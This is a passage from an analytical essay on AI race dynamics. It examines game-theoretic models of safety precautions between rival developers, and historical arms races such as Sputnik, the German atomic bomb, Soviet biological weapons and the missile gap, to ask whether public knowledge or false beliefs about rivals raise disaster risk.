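Another argument for openness concerns a rival's actions rather than its strength. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance in the leading technology adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and no longer have a reason to continue.

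If news of a stop travels slowly, the company that stops first risks falling behind for a long time before its rival responds, so there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. This result supports the view that knowledge makes races safer, and it doesn't depend on the formula for private information.

But more openness can do harm in their model. Each company may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever. In that case, a moderate improvement in monitoring can make things worse, because a company that will soon learn of its rival's stop loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. With still better monitoring, stopping at once becomes stable again.

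### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In both race models so far, only the winner's system can go wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's weight, γ, ranges from one half, where both states' safety levels count equally, to 1, where only the winner's counts.

The risk rises in all three information cases as the loser's share grows, because precautions become a public good that benefits everyone but burdens only the party taking them. A state that is careful and loses has mostly protected a world in which its rival has won, which it values at only 1 − *e*. Under no information, this multiplies a state's safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*), which is 0.55 with *e* = 0.9 and equal weights. In the illustrated race at *m* = 6, the risk then rises from 5% to 48%.

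There is also an opposite effect if enmity is below its maximum. Weak states become more careful, since their choices matter even when they lose. In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of an earlier version of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager concluded that the first effect is stronger. They suggested that policymakers who expect losers to cause disasters should focus more on the strongest developers and give them reasons not to skimp on safety, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

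The weighted average probably understates the risk. If two states each build a system with a 50% chance of disaster, the average is 50%, the same as for a single system. But if the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 75%. The model includes a second dangerous project's effect on how careful the states are, but not the added chance of disaster from the project itself.

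### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases, sorted by how far the laggard was from a capable leader and by whether capabilities were public.

| Gap | Information | Case | Risk, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Public | Space race after Sputnik | High |
| Small | Private | South Africa's nuclear weapons | Low |
| Large | Public | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Low |
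| Large | Private | Long-range missiles in the 1950s | High |

The missile case is the missing Soviet lead that later sections examine. The other three fit the model less well than the table suggests.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. The launch surprised policymakers, Eisenhower raised the programme's priority, and an American satellite followed four months later. On this account, the United States raced harder because it learned that its rival was close.

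The evidence that officials were surprised is weak. Eisenhower's administration knew that a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957, according to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in a CIA journal. The CIA has since released 59 documents on Sputnik and Soviet missiles. The launch caught the public, not officials, unprepared, Riechmann (2017) reported for the Associated Press in *Declassified documents say U.S. knew Sputnik was soon to orbit*. Intelligence officers had also warned the White House that a Soviet launch could be a propaganda victory, according to The Space Review's *The spooks and the Sputniks*.

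The CIA has an interest in showing that it gave good warning, but if this account is right, the administration knew that the Soviet Union was close and still didn't hurry. The change came after the public found out. That suggests the cause was prestige and domestic pressure, which the model leaves out, more than new information about a rival's capability. The American programme sped up, but the case doesn't show that engineers dropped precautions to do it. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a note that the space race was probably less risky than many others. Their example of its dangers is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

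South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971. It assembled its first bomb in 1979, had built five more by 1990, and dismantled its bombs in 1990 and 1991. (Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear, but South Africa's bombs were simpler fission weapons.) Because outsiders didn't know how far it had got, no rival began a programme in response, and foreign governments reacted only moderately, though the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it.

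This is a fair example of secrecy preventing a reaction, but it hardly looks like a close race. The capable leaders that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention are the two superpowers, which had possessed nuclear weapons for decades and were not racing South Africa to build them. The risks in their account are isolation, retaliation and the spread of weapons to other countries, whereas the model is about accidents caused by a state skimping on safety, and the case contains no evidence on those.

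Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states have given up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The size of most nuclear arsenals is public knowledge, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state that can see how far behind it is has no reason to race. They mention Argentina and Brazil as countries that could have built weapons but did not, and attribute North Korea's decision to build them to its high enmity. But a simpler explanation is that, under the treaty, states that stay out receive technology, while states that race face strong international retaliation. The model includes neither these rewards nor these punishments, so the case can't show that public knowledge kept these states from racing. Argentina and Brazil were also each other's rivals and about equally advanced, so one could just as well classify them as close rivals with public information,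 for which the model predicts a dangerous race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues built the model and also chose the table's cases, one for each cell, so the table can show that the model's ideas apply to real events but can't test them. A test would need a rule for choosing cases, a measure of the gap that doesn't depend on how the race turned out, and evidence about precautions. It would also need an estimate of decisiveness for each race, which the table leaves out, because the model's main claim is that the effect of public information depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned readers not to change their minds much because of any single model, including their own.

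They discuss decisiveness separately, using the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. The United States spent 0.4% of its national income on the project in 1944. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere.

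This fits the idea that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive, but it has other explanations. The United States entered the war at the end of 1941, which also raised enmity. The scientists checked Teller's worry with calculations and found such a disaster improbable, though some remained uneasy until the test. And being more certain that a bomb will work doesn't make a small lead more likely to win, because two projects equally certain to succeed can finish at nearly the same time.

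Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. This may be the article's best support for the view that better knowledge calms a race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that work on the bomb continued after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then, knowing about the rival wasn't enough to stop the work.

### How decisive is an AI race?

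Nobody has measured *m* directly for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it indirectly. They expect it to be low while a technology is new and researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high in the final stages or when a new technology refines an existing one. In 2023 they placed AI near the low end, citing a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of AI that outperforms people at every job task by 2060. They also warned that hype about rapid progress could itself make a race more dangerous.

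By that standard, estimates of *m* should have gone up since. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to slow frontier AI development so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. As Fudenberg and Koh describe in their paper on pacing, over 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking Washington to support international work on the tools needed for a slowdown. People who expected progress to take decades probably wouldn't have done this. But rapid progress doesn't by itself make a race decisive, and it didn't with the bomb. If every laboratory improves quickly along the same path, a small lead may last only a few weeks.

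That is why it matters how fast followers catch up. Chinese laboratories release models that can do much of what American models can, perhaps partly by imitating them. (A later section covers the measured lag.) If a rival can soon copy whatever the leader builds, being first is worth less. In the model, this appears mainly as lower enmity, since *e* measures how much a state loses when its rival wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same point about fighter jets. Even bitter rivals wouldn't cut many corners to be first with a slightly better aircraft. At *m* = 6, two evenly matched states choose a safety level of 0.37 if *e* is 0.9, and take full precautions once *e* falls to a third.

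Fast catch-up also has a drawback, because it keeps rivals close together. Near ties are the most dangerous situation when capabilities are public, and a leader whose advantage disappears within months has little time for safety. Public models may make a race look closer than it is, because a follower that matches them could still be well behind the stronger models that companies use internally.

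AI might instead start to do much of the work of improving AI. The laboratory with the best system would then keep extending its lead, and being a few weeks ahead at the right moment could settle the race, which would make both *m* and *e* high. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider public information more dangerous than private information in that situation, and level rivals would take almost no precautions. In the model, a side that was far ahead could be careful again, because the laggard could no longer win by cutting corners. But the model fixes each side's capability from the start, so it can't represent a lead that grows, or a laggard that acts early because it expects the lead to grow.

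It is unclear whether this feedback is strong enough to produce a decisive lead. AI companies already use their models to write code, but faster programming speeds up a laboratory's progress only to the extent that programming was limiting it. Experiments on large models also need chips, which faster programming doesn't supply. A laboratory can gain from automation and still stay within reach of its rivals, especially if they are automating too.

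Watching how hard companies race doesn't show whether small leads decide the race either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which fits a model of an AI race to assumed targets, explains that the share of effort companies put into racing reveals only the product of how strongly effort affects who wins and how large the prize is. Companies might race because a small advantage would decide the outcome, or because the prize is so large that even a slightly better chance is worth pursuing. To separate the two, a modeller has to choose a value for one of them. The paper therefore assumes a value for what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness rather than measuring it.

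Even a race that nobody can win decisively may be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing has no finish line, and a company's profit rises steadily with its own capability and falls with its rival's. In one example, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they might either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, both sides take full precautions when decisiveness is low enough. The results differ because, without a finish line, each step forward is profitable whether or not it leads to victory.

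A state's behavior also depends on how decisive it believes the race to be. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which amounts to a belief that both *m* and *e* are very high. The model assumes that both sides know the true value of *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption in future work, and point out that a state that considers the race indecisive might still cut corners because it believes its rival considers the race decisive. Knowing the rival's capability exactly would not correct a mistaken belief about how decisive the rival thinks the race is.

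## The case that false beliefs about a rival are the greater danger

Both race models assume that each side knows the correct odds of how strong its rival is, so neither covers a government that is sure of something false. Some scholars think such governments make the worst decisions.

### From the security dilemma to an imagined AI race

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave this view its best-known form in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Jervis for the idea that states are too pessimistic about why a rival is arming. This pessimism worsens the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. In Jervis's account, the first state knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that its neighbour knows this too. It therefore sees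 no innocent reason for the neighbour to arm and treats the response as proof of hostility.

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, similarly fears that well-meaning experts will one day become convinced of an "AGI gap". By this he means that a rival has a real chance, say over 10%, of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The experts would then call for a national sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, whose peak spending Belfield puts at the modern equivalent of about US$84 billion a year. If the rival turned out not to be racing, the sprint would only have made a dangerous technology arrive sooner. He thinks the most likely case is an American project started out of fear of a Chinese one.

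Two years later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to do the same. They say that China doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Most of this evidence concerns China's public behavior, and a state racing in secret might look much the same. But Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans act as though it already is.

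A government can misjudge a rival's capability and think it is behind when it is ahead. Belfield worries mainly about mistakes over intentions, where a government thinks its rival is racing when it isn't. Governments have also refused to believe a rival that truthfully said it had stopped. Each of these mistakes has an opposite, such as underrating a rival or trusting one that cheats. Mistakes about capability can be much easier to correct than mistakes about intentions, because a photograph can show how many bombers are on an airfield but not what their owner plans to do with them.

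### What a false belief does in the race model

The calculations below extend the two models' formulas for public information to give a rough idea of what happens when a competitor confidently misjudges a rival's progress. Neither paper contains them.

Suppose that the higher score always wins and that enmity (*e*) is 0.5. The leader has a capability of 0.75 and the laggard 0.5, so the gap (Δ) is 0.25. As before, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the laggard chooses 1 − *e* times that level, or 0.25. These choices make their scores equal, and the leader wins because it can stay very slightly ahead. The risk of disaster is 50%.

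If the stronger side wrongly believes it is 0.25 behind, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, as a laggard would, and its score rises to 0.5. It still wins, by a larger margin than it needed, but the risk is 75%. More generally, a leader that mistakes its lead for an equal deficit multiplies its safety level by 1 − *e*. As long as the gap is smaller than *e*, this raises the risk by the size of the gap, whatever the enmity. At *e* = 0.9, the same mistake raises the risk from 72% to 97%, again by 25 percentage points.

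Being unsure would have been better here. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula for private information, a side with capability 0.75 that is unsure of its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.5, the same as if it knew the truth. But the match is a coincidence. A side with capability 0.3 and the same lead of 0.25 would choose only 0.2 if it were unsure, slightly less than the 0.25 it would choose if it wrongly believed it was behind. A confident false belief is therefore not always more dangerous than uncertainty, even in this simple model.

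The table shows other mistakes in the original race. In each row, one side is mistaken, while the other knows the truth and doesn't notice its rival's mistake.

| Mistaken belief | Winner | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stronger side | 0.5 | 50% |
| Stronger side thinks it is 0.25 behind | Stronger side | 0.25 | 75% |
| Stronger side thinks the two are level | Stronger side | 0 | 100% |
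| Stronger side thinks it is 0.5 ahead | Weaker side | 0.25 | 75% |
| Weaker side thinks the two are level | Weaker side | 0 | 100% |
| Weaker side thinks it is 0.5 behind | Stronger side | 0.5 | 50% |

A laggard that thinks it is level drops all its precautions, because level rivals do so in this limit. It then wins a race it would otherwise have lost, and disaster is certain. If the leader notices the mistake in time, it can stay ahead by cutting its safety level to just under 0.25, which still leaves a risk of 75%, or more if losers can also cause disasters.

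A leader that overrates its lead takes full precautions, and a laggard with a safety level of 0.25 overtakes it. But this mistake can make the race safer if the rival notices it. A laggard that knew the leader was taking full precautions could win with a safety level of almost 0.75, and the risk would fall to about 25%. A weaker side that mistakenly thinks it is 0.5 behind can also make the race safer, because a leader that noticed the mistake could win with a safety level of almost 0.75.

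The size of the imagined gap matters too. If the stronger side believes it is behind by 0.5 or more, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, the same as if it knew the truth, because it sees no point in cutting corners in a race it thinks it can't win. The Americans who believed in the missile gap instead called for more missiles, an option the model doesn't include.

The most damaging error in these terms is the one Belfield describes, racing against a rival that does not exist. A side with no rival would take full precautions and run no risk. If it wrongly believes that a rival is 0.25 behind, it chooses a precaution level of 0.5 and runs a 50% risk. If it believes that the rival is level, it takes no precautions.

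### Where the errors come from

Analysts who can't see what a rival is doing often assume that it knows whatever they know. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote to a senior official that if this was true of the Germans, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". That was a year before American bombs were due. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and reasoned entirely from what his own side could do.

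Planning for the worst case can be sensible when being caught unprepared would be terrible. A government may rightly prepare for a German atomic bomb that it considers only 20% likely. Officials go wrong when they forget that the worst case was an assumption and start treating it as an estimate, which is easy to do once budgets and careers depend on the worst case.

Some people also gain from raising the alarm. Compton's fears seem to have been genuine, but they also supported the faster American programme he wanted. Belfield suggests that armed forces and their suppliers have a lasting reason to overstate threats, because doing so brings them money. Rendall and colleagues see something similar in AI, where much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated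 foreign dangers. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from other sources.

The "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s shows how such an interest can prolong a false belief. According to Belfield, American estimates between 1954 and 1957 put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds, but the Soviet Union had only 30 of the main type in 1956 and built 93 in total. The United States enlarged its bomber force to more than 2,500. By 1958 the CIA had evidence that Soviet production was slowing. The US Air Force replied that the missing bombers might be coming from factories that spy planes had not yet photographed.

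Rivals sometimes encourage these mistakes. At a Soviet air show in 1955, ten bombers flew past the crowd, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers counted 28. From that figure, Western analysts projected a fleet of 800 by 1960. Two years after the show, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think Soviet leaders expected the United States to give up the race and accept their demands if it felt far behind, but it built more missiles instead.

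Genuine evidence can also mislead. In July 1956 an American spy plane photographed 30 of the bombers at a single base. Analysts multiplied 30 by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not knowing that those 30 were the whole fleet.

Secrecy then makes the error harder to find. A government with evidence against an alarm may be unable to publish it without revealing how it got it. People with access to secret information can also be too impressed by it. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, later wrote that "My clearances had been my undoing." As Belfield retells it, Ellsberg and his colleagues had read secret estimates that exaggerated the Soviet threat, and thought they understood it better than generals or the president did. Few outsiders could challenge the estimates because few could see them.

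Institutions that try to correct for one error can produce the opposite one. In 1976, after critics complained that the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces were too low, the agency let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, review them. Most of the panel already agreed with the critics. The panel predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 bombers of a new type by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. The panel's defenders say it was nevertheless right about how Soviet generals thought about nuclear war, which is harder to measure.

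### The German atomic bomb

German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, shortly before the Second World War. Refugee physicists in Britain and the United States, many of them Jewish, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first and pressed both governments to act. Information from inside Germany was scarce and came in fragments from many sources. Preston (2017) argues that this uncertainty, combined with a fear of the worst case, led the Allies to build the bomb themselves.

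American fears peaked in mid-1942, as the project moved from research to production. At about the same time, German leaders decided against a large programme. Belfield gives three reasons: they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war; they needed the labour and raw materials elsewhere; and Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, couldn't guarantee that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. German physicists continued modest reactor research. Scientists in both countries knew roughly the same physics, but the Germans thought a bomb would be harder to build.

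The Germans also misjudged their rival. Time magazine reported that Samuel Goudsmit, who led an Allied scientific intelligence mission in Europe, told a Senate hearing after the war that top German physicists had thought atomic bombs were "a hundred years away" and the Allies even further from success than Germany was. That is hard to reconcile with Belfield's three or four years, and Goudsmit may have been reporting a careless remark. Still, the Germans plainly didn't think they were in a close race. Their error was the opposite of the Allies', and it kept Germany from racing.

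The Allies learned the truth gradually. Some writers believe that Paul Rosbaud, a publisher in Germany who spied for the British, had already reported the German decision in 1942. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, the abstract of a talk to American physicists, traces this claim to a 1986 book and calls the evidence thin. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and it saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need.

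The British passed this on, but it did not satisfy Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project. In January 1944 he agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but wrote that he couldn't accept this as final while there were still reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November 1944, after studying captured documents and laboratories, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and their materials.

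Little changed as the threat faded. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, left late in 1944 because he saw no further purpose in his work, and he was the only scientist to resign for that reason. According to Belfield, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why. But a reader of Belfield's essay points out that those colleagues had the same information, so secrecy can't fully explain why they stayed.

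The project's aim moved from Germany to Japan, which had no serious atomic programme. Rotblat later told Arjun Makhijani that the scientists had never imagined using the bomb against Japan. But officials had considered it by June 1943, when Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, told President Roosevelt that a Japanese target would change the emphasis of the work. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities the following month.

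This history only partly supports the view that false beliefs are the greater danger. Belfield's guess is that fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, since a costly programme would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He also concedes that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew in 1939. Few of them were sure that a German bomb was on its way, but they judged it too dangerous to assume that it wasn't.

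Groves reasoned the same way in 1944, when the evidence was much better. It is hard to say what proof would have satisfied him, since the absence of a factory is difficult to prove. But the case clearly shows that the timing of knowledge matters. Solid news of the German decision in the summer of 1942 would have arrived just as American officials were choosing whether to build factories. By the time it came two years later, the project had its own momentum and there was another enemy to use the bomb on.

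### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. But according to Belfield, the Soviet Union believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and wrongly assumed that they would cheat. Partly for that reason, it broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

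Nixon had publicly told the truth about ending the American biological weapons programme. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections, so a Soviet official who suspected a trick had no direct way to check. The case is a warning that openness alone may not calm a race, because a state that has stopped must also be able to prove it. Soviet officials got their first proper look in December 1991, nineteen years after the signing, when a delegation toured former American weapons sites. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who was on the tour, came away convinced that the American programme had ended.

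The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is the case in this section closest to the accidental disaster in the race models. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. (Emery-Xu and colleagues, who use the outbreak as an example, misdate it to 1982 and put the deaths at over 100.) But the false belief about the United States may have had little to do with the leak. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for decades before the treaty, and such a leak could have happened without any American programme, real or imagined.

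It is also unclear how far the belief in American cheating drove the Soviet programme as a whole. Belfield remarks, in a reply to a reader, that many officials, officers and managers had a stake in the programme's growth and influenced how the country saw its needs. If so, the belief may have been partly an excuse. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a somewhat different motive. Soviet biologists said that they put performance before safety because the United States might catch up, which suggests that they thought they were ahead. Evidence about what Soviet leaders privately believed is much thinner than the American record on the German bomb. The case therefore supports the view less strongly than the programme's scale would suggest.

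### When the truth is no safer

Critics of this view can reply that a true belief about a close rival may be just as dangerous. In the race model, two level sides that know they are level take no precautions if the higher score always wins, and disaster is certain. Suppose instead that each is wrongly convinced that it is 0.25 ahead, with *e* = 0.5 as before. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. A shared error has halved the danger. (It could do harm elsewhere, since Rendall and colleagues warn that two states might go to war because both expect to win.)

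According to Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the main purpose of the project's secrecy was to keep the Germans from finding out how hard the Allies were working on a bomb. Had the Germans known in 1942 that American physicists were about to start a chain reaction in Chicago, they might have reconsidered their decision not to race for a bomb. Accurate knowledge could then have started the race that the Allies mistakenly thought they were in. It is unclear whether secrecy prevented this. Wellerstein found little published work on what Germany and its partners knew, and cautions that their failure to build a bomb doesn't prove they were unaware of the Allied project.

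Some arms races have also gone ahead on good information, possibly including the battleship competition before the First World War, which Belfield mentions. Governments have also underrated rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Readers of Belfield's essay objected that he based his lesson on two cases that suited it and mentioned the others only in passing. One added that hindsight makes the fears of 1939 look more foolish than they were, since a Nazi bomb was a real possibility.

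Belfield replied that he had meant to write a cautionary tale and had not tried to show that imagined races are more common than missed ones. He called that an open question that someone should study, and nobody in the exchange offered a count of either kind. He expects governments to overrate their rivals more often than they underrate them, because officials are cautious by habit and because armed forces get money by pointing to threats, not by offering reassurance.

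## How American estimates produced the missile gap

The CIA has released about 200 documents on the missile gap, so readers can trace in detail how the American government came to overrate its rival. From 1957, its analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. These forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret assessments that the CIA, the State Department and the armed services prepared together.

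The "gap" was the difference between two forecasts, the number of missiles the United States had scheduled and the number its analysts expected the Soviet Union to have (Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection the CIA published). In late 1957 the US Air Force planned to have 24 Atlas missiles, the first American ICBMs, ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 if it rushed.

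### The forecasts and the true numbers

*Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written in the early 1970s by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter, gives the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. The table compares this number with the main forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Forecast by the agencies together | Air Force forecast | True number of Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
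| December 1957 | Up to 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959; 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | Same | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | 10 missiles in 1959, 100 in 1960, 500 in 1961 or 1962 | Same | 4 in mid-1960, 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961, 350–450 in mid-1963 | 185 and 640 | 4 and 91 |
| August 1960 | No agreement: 400 ICBMs in mid-1963 (CIA director), 200 (Army and Navy) | 700 | 91 |
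| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961, 150–300 in mid-1963 | At least 120, and 550 | 4 and 91 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers now, 75–125 in mid-1963 | About 50 in mid-1961, 250 in mid-1963 | 4 and 91 |

The first two forecasts count missiles with trained crews at finished sites, and the later ones mostly count launchers. In an example that analysts worked out in 1957, 500 missiles shared 250 launchers, so the early figures should be roughly halved for comparison, which still leaves them far too high.

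Histories of the period disagree about the size of each side's missile force in 1961. For the Soviet Union, some give four, which is the number of launchers in mid-1961 according to Parkinson and Potter. Others give ten, the low end of the September 1961 estimate, which counted every launcher that could fire at the United States, including any at the Soviet test range. Analysts thought that each launcher probably had at least one missile in reserve, so a count of missiles would be higher still. For the United States, histories give about 40 or 57. The Air Force was adding Atlas missiles throughout the year, and the higher figure is probably from the end of it. By any of these figures, the United States had at least four times as many as the Soviet Union.

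### How analysts arrived at 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test. By December American analysts had detected four launches from a new test range at Tyuratam in Soviet Central Asia. Two had put the first Sputniks into orbit, and the analysts couldn't tell whether the others had tested a missile or a satellite launcher. Even so, they moved their forecast for the first usable missiles from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing note *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

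The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) set two milestones, which it described as arbitrary: ten prototype missiles with trained crews at finished sites, and 500 missiles in the same state. It estimated that Soviet engineers would need 20 to 50 test flights before the first ten were ready.

Then they worked out whether the Soviet economy could support 500 missiles. They assumed that factories would start at six or seven missiles a month and reach 40 a month after 10 to 14 months. The factories might have to make more than 700, to allow for testing, training and spares. The analysts costed four ways of basing the missiles, from railway trains to hardened underground sites, at between US$2.2 billion and US$3.5 billion. The launch and guidance crews would need about 28,000 men. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could afford any of these systems, and that it could have 100 missiles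 about a year after its first ten and 500 missiles two or at most three years after its first ten.

These calculations showed what Soviet industry could build if Soviet leaders ordered it to. The analysts acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of launch sites or preparations for mass production, and no evidence that the Soviet Union planned this particular programme. They assumed that its leaders wanted a large force as soon as possible. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) kept the figures of 100 and 500 but moved the dates back slightly. It described the numbers in a footnote as arbitrary measures of Soviet capacity, not estimates of what the Soviet Union would want or have, but anyone who heard only "500 by 1962" would have taken it for a prediction.

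The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to the earlier bomber gap. American analysts had estimated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to hit what they assumed were its targets. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers on photographs of Soviet bombers. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory made bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, and so produced about half as many as the Air Force thought.

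After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast but still believed that the Soviet Union was building a force to cripple the United States. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number, 500. His account relies partly on interviews, and analysts looking for a round number might have picked 500 anyway. But his account would explain why the number survived the discovery that the bombers didn't exist.

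### Tests without launch sites

Soviet engineers tested fewer missiles than the analysts had expected, so in 1958 the agencies set their date for the first ten Soviet missiles six months later, as the CIA afterwards recorded. That November, officials who re-examined the forecast wrote, in a document the CIA has released, that the threat had so far been "largely psychological in nature". In August 1959 a panel of missile experts led by Laurence Hyland, an aircraft company executive, counted 25 Soviet test flights, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected by then. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was working at a "deliberate" pace and not in a rush.

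In their next forecast, approved in February 1960, the agencies tried to judge what the Soviet Union intended to build. They based the low end on the output of one factory and the high end on two. But they admitted, in a document the State Department has since published as *National Intelligence Estimate*, that an exhaustive search had neither established a production rate nor positively identified a launch site outside the test range. They believed that mass production had begun, because more than two years had passed since the first tests, most tests had succeeded, and the Soviet Union had been testing more often since early 1959.

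This inference was reasonable but wrong. The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds. Its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and the missile needed huge launch sites with their own railway lines. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. But the SS-6 was reliable, and Soviet engineers kept launching it, including for their space programme. Parkinson and Potter consider these continued tests both the analysts' strongest evidence and the cause of their mistake.

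The failure to find launch sites could mean either that few existed or that nobody had looked in the right places. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's research on missile production, estimated from American experience that a missile programme as large as the one forecast would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Parkinson and Potter report that analysts could explain why they had not seen the launchers, since spy planes had missed large areas, but not why they had seen no sign of such a large construction effort.

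Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the episode for the CIA in its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), explains that analysts did not think they could treat a lack of firm evidence as proof that the missiles weren't there. In a February 1961 note in the same file, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote that he would have preferred to give no numbers for Soviet production and deployment because the evidence was so fragmentary. He felt he had to give them because the missile was the one threat for which the United States had no answer.

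The armed services interpreted this thin evidence in ways that suited their budgets. A big Soviet force would justify a big American one, which the Air Force would run, and the Air Force gave the highest forecasts. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, even told audiences that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest forecasts. In June 1961 they put the Soviet force at "a few", which was correct.

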